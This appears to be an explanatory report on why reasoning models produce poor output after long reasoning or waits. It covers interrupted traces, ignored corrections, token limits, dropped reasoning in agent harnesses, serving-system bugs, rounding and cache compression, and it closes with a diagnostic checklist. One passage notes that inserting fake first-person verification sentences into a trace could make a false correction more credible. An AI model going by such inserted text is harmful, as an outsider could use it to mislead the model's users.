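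One of these runs shows that losing even a little reasoning can make the difference. The problem asks for the probability that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that she won some prize. GPT-OSS had found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, and was double-checking this number when the request arrived. It closed the trace and wrote out the solution correctly up to the last division, where it turned 1/210 ÷ 115/210 into 1/105 instead of 1/115. The model had skipped only checking, which is the part of a trace that looks most wasteful.

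Larger models were no more robust to the inserted request. GPT-OSS-120B ended its trace abruptly in 52.8% of runs, compared with 30.7% for the 20B version, and the larger R1-distilled Llama model also lost a lot of accuracy on AIME when the request came early. Larger models may follow the instruction more faithfully. The wording of the request probably also contributes, because a passage that announces an immediate solution is most naturally followed by one. A milder request might do less damage, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

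Getting a model to think in fewer words didn't protect it either, at least with the one method tested. When a prompt asked for very brief notes, Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

### Corrections that arrive too late

To test how models handle new information, Wu and colleagues altered each maths problem and later sent a correction that restored the original. In one AIME problem about paths across an 8 × 8 grid, the model was first given an 18 × 18 grid and learned the true size partway through its reasoning. For programming tasks, the updates changed details such as the name of a function or the range of a variable, or added test cases. GPT-5 drafted the changes and the researchers checked every one.

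The researchers gave the models the altered problems without any correction, to rule out that they might have remembered the original answers from training. Almost none of the models' answers matched the original ones, so the models were evidently solving the altered problems.

Corrections often failed to take effect, and late ones did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 60%. At the 30% cut point, about 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and goes on with the old version. In one trace about judges' scores, the model kept returning to the fact that the original problem gave a range from 0, while the correction gave a range from 1. (Another printed example pairs a problem about an octagon with a trace about colouring a grid, apparently by mistake.)

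GPT-5 sorted the errors and agreed with the researchers' labels in 88% of the 50 cases they checked, so the 80% figure is approximate. The figure also doesn't apply to every model, since GPT-OSS rarely showed this behaviour. The problem was worse in maths than in programming.

The model's doubt is more reasonable than it looks, because the correction appeared inside the trace, where a model normally finds only its own writing. Although the system prompt had warned that updates might come, the model could easily mistake a sudden claim that the problem is different for its own mistake. By then, the trace may also contain thousands of tokens about the old problem. Similarly, Serval's bookkeeping model kept counting from a wrong number that someone had put in its history.

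Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by surrounding the correction with a few sentences, again in the first person, stating that it came from the user and that the model had verified this and needed to update its reasoning. This prompt guidance eliminated the loss for the main models on GSM-8K and MATH-500 but only reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 remained fragile on programming tasks. A differently worded version worked about as well. Sending the correction as a new user message was slightly less effective than the guidance but better than inserting the correction without explanation.

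The guidance works by including a false claim that a check took place. A harness can do this safely if the source of the correction is known. But an outsider who could insert the same sentences into a trace could presumably make a false correction more credible too.

Continuing after a correction usually takes fewer tokens than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming tasks, total reasoning with guidance never exceeded 110% of that in an uninterrupted run. Starting again after a correction 90% of the way through would bring the total to about 190%. But if the correction comes late in a hard maths problem, a user who cares more about accuracy than speed would probably do better to ask the corrected question in a new conversation.

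Interrupting the model mid-sentence or at the end of a paragraph made no clear difference. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), which trained a model to accept outside feedback during its reasoning, found that feedback worked less well at fixed intervals than at chosen points, because it often arrived mid-argument. Perhaps interruptions do less harm when the model has finished a thought, even if finishing a paragraph makes no difference. The same paper reports that a model without the special training responded less to feedback, so training models for interruptions may prevent some of the failures.

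None of this tests the largest commercial models directly. Their developers don't let outsiders edit a reasoning trace in progress, so Wu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its steps in the answer instead. All three failures appeared. But the model performed far worse this way than with internal reasoning on, and the researchers warn against treating the test as a measure of that internal reasoning.

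### When the tokens run out

If a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, generation stops before it can write an answer. The limit usually covers the trace and the answer together. The model can't plan for the limit when it isn't included in the text it reads, and it normally isn't.

In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes moving a chat application to a newer interface. A prompt that needed complex reasoning produced reasoning-related events but no answer. The programmer noticed that the stalled responses always contained exactly 2,048 output tokens. This was the default limit, and reasoning had used all of it.

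Long reasoning can itself cause a missing answer when the reasoning and the answer share a token limit. If the limit is 2,048 tokens, a 1,500-token trace leaves room for a short answer, but a trace that needs 2,100 tokens is cut off before the answer begins, however good the reasoning is. Raising the limit or lowering the effort setting would fix this, unless the model is stuck in a loop.

A program can distinguish this failure from others by reading the stop reason returned with the response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate stop reasons for responses that ended naturally, reached the token limit or filled the context window, and advises developers to treat those that filled the context window as truncated. If the program ignores the stop reason, the user may see a blank response or one that stops mid-sentence with no explanation.

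### Losing the reasoning behind earlier work

An agent works in many turns, in which it reasons, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, and reads the result. Before each turn, the harness assembles the text that the model will read. If the harness leaves out the earlier reasoning, that text shows the model's past actions but not the reasons for them.

For two weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, accidentally deleted reasoning it was meant to keep. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Anthropic caches recent text so that it doesn't have to process it again, and after an hour the cached copy would be gone anyway. The change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and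 then go back to keeping everything.

A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, because each request was set to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If a user came back after lunch and worked with the model for 20 more turns, the model should have had the reasoning from all 20, but it had only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning from the current turn.

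The model kept working, but users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic attributes the apparent forgetfulness and repetition to the bug, which affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until 10 April. The constant deletions also invalidated the cache, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This is the best-documented case of odd output after a long pause, but it was the user who paused, and the model was idle for that hour. Someone who left a long task running, came back after lunch and found the agent repeating itself could easily have blamed the length of the run.

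The report doesn't measure how much harm the bug did, and two other changes make the complaints harder to interpret. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users found Claude Code less intelligent after the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. A complaint from the last days of March could therefore be about lost reasoning, shorter reasoning or both. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, which lowered scores on one test by 3% and was later withdrawn. Anthropic says its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, unlike in its 2025 server faults.

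### What MiniMax measured

The Chinese company MiniMax has published figures for the same kind of loss in its own model, M2. For each turn t, write rₜ for the reasoning, aₜ for the action and oₜ for the tool's result. The history H that the model reads at the next turn is then

with reasoning kept: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ

with reasoning removed: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

MiniMax (2025) compared the two on five tests of agents:

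| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, conversations with a simulated customer | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp, hard searches on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA, tasks for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench, professional tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report, describes a comparison in which the researchers stripped the reasoning from all earlier turns before each new request. It gives no figures for the comparison, but claims that keeping the reasoning brought especially large gains in web search and software engineering. The published scores support this claim for web search but not for software engineering. Keeping the reasoning made the least difference on SWE-bench Verified, the only software test in the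 table, perhaps because the edited code itself preserves much of what the model had worked out.

The comparison is more controlled than the Claude Code case, but MiniMax, which sells the model, reported it without error margins. The company published it to persuade developers to send the reasoning back, after finding that many applications left it out. MiniMax trained M2 on histories that included the reasoning, so removing it both takes away information and gives the model an unfamiliar kind of text. The scores don't show how much each of these matters.

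Losing old text isn't always harmful. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes later search tests in which all earlier replies and tool results were dropped once they filled 30% of the context window, so that the search could continue. In one of these tests, the newer M2.7 scored 77.8 on BrowseComp. *Reasoning Cache* improved accuracy by replacing old reasoning with a summary. Both deletions were deliberate, and in *Reasoning Cache* the conclusions were kept.

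OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for what reasoning to keep reflect the same distinction. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still using tools. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* requires developers to return the reasoning from the model's last turn complete and unchanged, and recommends returning the reasoning from earlier turns too. A harness that applies one company's rule to another company's model may silently remove reasoning the model needs.

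### Dropped connections and background jobs

In an ordinary request, a program stays connected until the answer is complete. In a background job, the server keeps generating the answer after the connection ends. OpenAI offers background jobs for tasks that take several minutes. The program receives an identifier, checks from time to time whether the job is queued, in progress or finished, and collects the result.

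Closing the connection cancels an ordinary request to OpenAI, but a background job keeps running unless it is explicitly cancelled. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* shows that a job stopped this way is marked as cancelled. A timeout on the user's side has the same effect as a lost connection. One of OpenAI's programming libraries times out after ten minutes by default, although the job may still be running normally.

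A finished result can also be lost, because the server deletes it after about ten minutes if the developer has told OpenAI not to store responses.

If the connection drops while text is arriving, the program can reconnect and ask for everything after the last numbered event it received. The dropped connection doesn't affect the model, and the server's copy of the text is complete. However, OpenAI warns developers that the signals that keep a connection open are numbered separately. A program that confuses the two sets of numbers could resume at the wrong place and show the user an answer with parts skipped or repeated. The model would appear to have become incoherent, but fetching the stored response again would show that the original text is intact.

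Recovery is riskier if the server has no complete copy, because the harness must then ask the model for the missing part. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, a guide to one such harness, describes two options: repeat the whole request, or keep the partial answer and have the model continue it. The harness also treats a stalled stream as an interruption, so it keeps the partial text and schedules a continuation. A long silence can therefore result in an answer written over two requests.

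According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, developers using Claude 4.5 and earlier can start the model's reply in the second request with the partial answer, and the model continues from there. For later models, the developer sends a new message that quotes the partial answer and asks the model to continue. Neither method can restore a partial reasoning trace, and the documentation advises resuming from the latest block of ordinary text.

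The model may therefore have to finish an argument without the reasoning that led to it. For example, an answer might break off after "The second method fails because". The original trace may have contained the reason, but the model now has to find one again, and it may find a different one or none. Even with most of the trace in place, the models that Iwase and colleagues tested often reached a different answer when they rewrote the end. The two halves of a recovered answer may well contradict each other, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

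Reported faults in background jobs mostly concern their status. Jha's *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API* (2025) describes cancelling a long job within a second of starting it. The server first listed the job as cancelled, but a few minutes later listed it as completed and returned the full response. This is one user's unconfirmed report, and the model was GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Responses API errors when using background mode* (2026) recorded a short disruption in which customers received errors. Neither report mentions garbled text.

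No known study links an interrupted background job to incoherent output. There has been little research on the subject, and such a study may exist, but for now the link is only a guess. A developer could easily test it by running the same requests with and without forced disconnections, saving both the server's copy and the text shown to the user, and checking whether the odd passages appear in one or both.

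## Can faults in the serving system cause strange output after a long wait?

A dropped connection can scramble what the user sees while the server's copy of the answer stays intact. Other faults change the text itself. A request passes through at least five stages on its way to the screen, and each can go wrong:

| Stage | What should happen | What a fault might do |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The request goes to a suitable server | A server set up for other work handles it |
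| Calculation | Chips compute a score for every possible next token | Rounding or a hardware error changes the scores |
| Stored attention data | The server saves intermediate results for earlier tokens and reads them again for each new one | The model works from a distorted record of the earlier text |
| Token selection | Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token | The likeliest token disappears, or an absurd one gets through |
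| Display | The user's app shows the tokens in order | Text is missing or repeated, or a timer keeps running after the answer has finished |

A display fault does not change the generated text. A fault in any other stage can put a wrong token into the text that the model continues from, so a brief fault can affect everything that follows.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such faults. It explains a wave of complaints about Claude in August and early September 2025.

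The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens, and those servers gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

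Heavy users had more chances to be affected. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being affected, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of getting at least one degraded answer. But follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the message before, so some users got a series of degraded answers while others noticed nothing.

The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Training can also cause mixed scripts in reasoning traces, but in this case the cause was the server configuration rather than the model.

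The third fault was in token selection. Before picking a token, Anthropic's software discards the unlikely ones, typically keeping those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Sorting all the tokens is slow when a model is spread over many chips, so the software used an approximate method to find the most likely ones.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation ran at different precisions and ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, which they removed in late August 2025 when they corrected the mismatch. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This bug sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong results.

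Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "Nice" 4%. If the serving software drops "Paris" from the options, it will pick "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Nice" 40% of the time. The user then gets a fluent but wrong answer, even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though engineers couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests the server was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method.

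None of the three faults depended on long thinking, and Anthropic doesn't link any of them to slow responses. But a user could easily have encountered both the faults and slow responses in the same weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, as saying there had already been capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

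### Why it took weeks to find them

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month, and it was still rolling out the last fixes in mid-September. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine traffic change.

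The company's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. Because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

Better tests might have caught some of this earlier. InfoQ also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of individual pieces of code). Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for someone to read.

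### A similar search at OpenAI

A few weeks later, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller faults but no single large one.

A bug in Codex's constrained sampling, which blocks tokens that don't fit a required format, made the model change language in the middle of an answer. The bug produced token sequences that were out-of-distribution for the model. In one example, an explanation of some code began with several sentences in English and finished in Korean. The Codex team estimates that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

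The symptom is much like Anthropic's stray Thai, but Anthropic's servers corrupted the probabilities of individual tokens. The Codex bug instead distorted the text the model was working from, and the model probably calculated correctly from that text.

Tibo also describes two problems that could arise in long sessions. When a command timed out, the model sometimes retried it with a longer limit, which kept the user waiting. When the context window was nearly full, the harness had the model summarise the conversation and start again from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as a session accumulated more of these summaries. A long session could therefore be slow, and could produce worse work because it had lost context, even if no single trace was too long.

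### Which faults grow with length?

A routing error strikes a request once, however long the answer is. A fault that can strike at any token adds up like a constant error rate per step. With an independent chance c per token, the chance of at least one corrupted token among n is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

The table uses an invented rate of one in a million and compares it with a fault that hits 1% of requests.

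| Tokens generated | Fault that hits 1% of requests | Fault that hits one token in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

Nobody has published a real rate for a commercial service. The calculation also counts corrupted tokens anywhere in the output, and most of a long output is reasoning that the user may never see. In a 500-token answer, the chance of a corrupted token is 0.05% whether the trace before it had 1,000 tokens or 100,000. A longer trace makes a strange answer more likely only if a corrupted token in the trace disrupts the reasoning after it.

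Radiation or electrical noise can cause such faults by flipping a bit in a chip, which is called a soft error. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) says that even one flipped bit can change a model's prediction. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) says that an error at one step can influence later tokens and grow into incoherent text.

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an experiment that flipped single bits during calculations in a medical model with 8 billion parameters, using 43 exam questions that the model normally got right. Flips in the 24 lowest-value bits had no effect. Flips in the highest eight changed the text in 84.9% of 86 trials but changed the chosen answer in only 5.8%. A test that scored only the answer would have missed nearly all of the damage, much as Anthropic's tests missed its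 faults.

The model in that experiment gave its answer early, before the damage had spread. A reasoning model answers at the end, so the damage might affect its answer more often, or the model might notice the mistake and recover. The researchers caused every flip themselves, so the experiment didn't measure how often flips happen in chips on their own.

### Rounding

Small numerical differences are normal even when nothing is broken. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the sum of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1.

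The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. Users of a hosted model control none of these. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of these settings at temperature zero, where the output should always be the same. For an R1-distilled Qwen model, the output varied between combinations on over 90% of MATH-500 problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

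A rounding difference matters when two tokens are almost tied. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores of the likeliest token and the runner-up, and let e₁ and e₂ be the changes that rounding makes to them. The runner-up overtakes if

e₂ − e₁ > s₁ − s₂

Yuan and colleagues show a case where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Either word would have been sensible, and the two texts diverged from that point. Rounding differences of this size switch the output between reasonable continuations, so they are a poor explanation for Thai in an English sentence.

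Short outputs can also diverge when the numerical format changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on six models of up to 7 billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of outputs differed, even though outputs were limited to 256 tokens. Outside the Qwen family, the first difference typically came after 34 to 50 tokens. Reasoning models produced identical outputs 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size, because they had more near-ties between candidate next tokens.

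Different outputs are not worse on average. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 arithmetic problems in both BF16 and FP16. It got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, so its total score was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. For a user asking one of those 19 questions, switching formats would have turned a right answer wrong, or the reverse, for no reason connected with the question.

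Scores varied more on hard problems with long traces. Yuan and colleagues tested the R1-distilled Qwen model on AIME 2024 in BF16 across 12 set-ups, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, compared with under 2 points for the two models without reasoning. However, 9 points on AIME is only about three problems, and the same model's standard deviation on the 500 problems of MATH-500 was 1.04 points. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem at a normal temperature, BF16 was no less stable than FP32 for this model.

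At temperature zero, the standard deviation of answer length across set-ups averaged about 9,200 tokens for one AIME problem, or about a minute and a half of waiting at 100 tokens per second. Pipis and colleagues often saw this model loop at that temperature, so much of the variation probably arose because some runs got stuck in loops and others didn't. In a model already prone to looping, a tiny rounding difference may therefore determine whether a run gets stuck.

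### Compressed attention data

The stored attention data, usually called the KV cache, grows with every token. On a long trace it can take up much of the chip's memory, so some providers compress it through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits.

Compression errors can build up as the model writes. The server stores slightly wrong numbers for the first tokens. The model uses them to compute the numbers for later tokens, so those are already slightly wrong before the server compresses them too. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *KVarN* by compressing the cache block by block during a text instead of all at once at the end. The error was larger with block-by-block compression, and it grew with the length of the text.

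They also measured the effect on Qwen3-4B with several compression methods, including their own, KVarN:

| Storage | Bits per number | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 61.1% | 12,477 | 82.6% | 3,857 |
| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0% | 12,408 | 79.2% | 3,925 |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5% | 12,794 | 77.8% | 3,957 |
| KVQuant | 2.4 | 40.0% | 14,794 | 67.5% | 5,021 |

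The AIME scores come from three runs on 30 problems, so small differences mean little. But the drop with KVQuant is large on both tests, and its traces were 19% longer on AIME and 30% longer on MATH-500.

Less severe compression does far less damage. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* reports that storing and processing the data with 8 bits lowered two newer Qwen models' scores by at most one or two points on reasoning tests with traces of up to tens of thousands of tokens. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* evaluates a method that uses even fewer bits. Its 4-bit version lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on most tests. Versions that used 3 bits for some or all of the data lowered scores on hard reasoning problems by about 20 points with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and by up to 8 points with the much larger MiniMax-M2.7. On a test of finding information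 in long texts, most of the loss came at 128,000 tokens and beyond.

Kübler and colleagues also found the clearest case of a fault that depends on context length. On a test of finding a fact hidden in a 128,000-token text, accuracy on NVIDIA's Hopper chips was 91% with 16-bit stored data but only 13% with 8-bit data. Attention combines the stored data by adding up one term for every token in the context. The chips kept these running totals less precisely than their documentation stated, which caused little error in short sums but a lot in sums of 100,000 terms. When the developers saved partial totals at full precision, accuracy rose to 89%. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips don't have the problem.

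So a user with a very long conversation could once have received much worse answers from a model that worked perfectly on short ones. But an ordinary reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens is much shorter than the length at which this fault was measured. It is unknown which commercial services, if any, were affected.

### When compression lengthens the trace

The extra tokens with KVQuant suggest another possible explanation for bad answers after long waits, which is that compression causes both. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and found that low-bit versions often reasoned for longer than the originals, with more steps and more repeated checking, even when their accuracy held up. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that traces had more loops and ran out of tokens more often with 2-bit compression. The effect was mild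 in Qwen3-32B and much stronger in Qwen3-8B.

Some servers save memory by deleting stored data for tokens that seem unimportant. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) reports that this can also lengthen traces when little memory is left. However, two of the deletion methods it tested did very well, and sometimes did better than keeping all the data.

In such cases, a decision about memory that the user never sees would cause both the long trace and the bad answer. A shorter reasoning budget would limit the trace without fixing that cause. However, compression to 2 or 3 bits is extreme, and Kurtić and colleagues advise against using the 3-bit versions in real services.

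A lack of free memory can also cause a long wait before a good answer. When Kurtić and colleagues sent a burst of requests to a server running Llama-3.3-70B with uncompressed data, its memory filled up and new requests had to queue. The slowest 1% of requests waited about 17 seconds or more for their first token. With 8-bit data, which is stored less accurately, that figure was only about 1.3 seconds.

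### What users report

In *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental 01-21, incredibly long response time, currently 131000s*, a user on Google's forum describes a thinking timer that ran for 131,000 seconds, about a day and a half, after a two-sentence message. A model generating 100 tokens per second would produce about 13 million tokens in that time, more than 20 times the roughly 602,000 tokens in the whole conversation. The user eventually decided that the timer was a bug in the interface, and a later attempt took 42 seconds.

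While waiting, the user had asked the same model what was wrong, and it suggested that it might be caught in a recursive loop. This was a guess, since the model had no access to the server's records, but it was convincing enough to keep the user waiting. The eventual answer was unusually generic. The user later reported that the model was back to normal, but never learned how long it had actually been computing.

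*Claude Opus in Antigravity sometimes stalls on thinking, then the output degrades*, another post on the forum, matches the complaint behind this topic almost exactly. It reports that in Antigravity, a Google programming tool, the model occasionally thinks for far longer than normal and then makes things up or loses track of the task. The poster suspects a fault in how the tool handles the model. But the post includes no logs, token counts or numbers of good and bad runs, so hard tasks, lost context and the poster's selective memory are just as possible as explanations.

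Even visible repetition may not come from the model. In *GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex repeats the same project-specific status messages* (2026), a user saw the same two progress messages several times in a row at maximum effort. The user couldn't tell whether the task was looping or the display was only repeating the messages.

### How to find the cause

A developer with access to the response's records can narrow down the cause with five checks. Someone using a chat app can do only some of them.

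| Check | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stop reason | Token limit reached | A long trace or a loop used up the tokens |
| | Normal end, but text is missing on screen | The display or the harness lost it |
| Tokens compared with seconds | Many tokens at the usual speed | The model really did write a long trace |
| | Few tokens and a long wait | A queue, a slow tool, a safety check or a stalled display |
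| Same prompt, several new conversations | Most runs go wrong | The prompt, the model or a fixed setting |
| | A run goes wrong now and then | Chance in sampling, or an intermittent fault |
| Long and short runs of that prompt | Long runs go wrong more often | Length, or early trouble that also made the run long |
| | No difference | Length is probably not the cause |
| Same model from another provider | The problem disappears | The first provider's servers or settings |
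| | The problem remains | The model or the prompt |

It makes sense to check the stop reason first because this is quick and often identifies the cause. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a developer reports getting an empty answer after turning reasoning off and setting a limit of 100 tokens. The stop reason was "length", and the record showed 100 reasoning tokens, so the model had apparently reasoned anyway and used up the limit.

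The token count should include the hidden trace. The best baseline for speed is normal runs on the same model. If a run produced the usual number of tokens but took five times as long, overthinking is unlikely to be the cause.

Reruns should start in a new conversation. A follow-up message such as "try again" leaves the bad answer in the conversation, and routing like Anthropic's may also send the message back to the same faulty server. A few clean runs don't rule out a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of runs, 20 reruns have an 18% chance of showing it, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

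If longer runs of the same prompt go wrong more often, the developer can randomly assign effort settings to test whether length is the cause.

Trying another provider is the most direct test of the serving system. It exposed the problem with DeepSeek's R1, whose traces were unreadable on one host but readable on another. It would also have worked in August 2025, when a configuration error on Anthropic's own servers didn't affect people who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Both providers need to use the same model version, prompt and settings. The developer should compare how often the output goes wrong, because rounding alone will make the wording differ.
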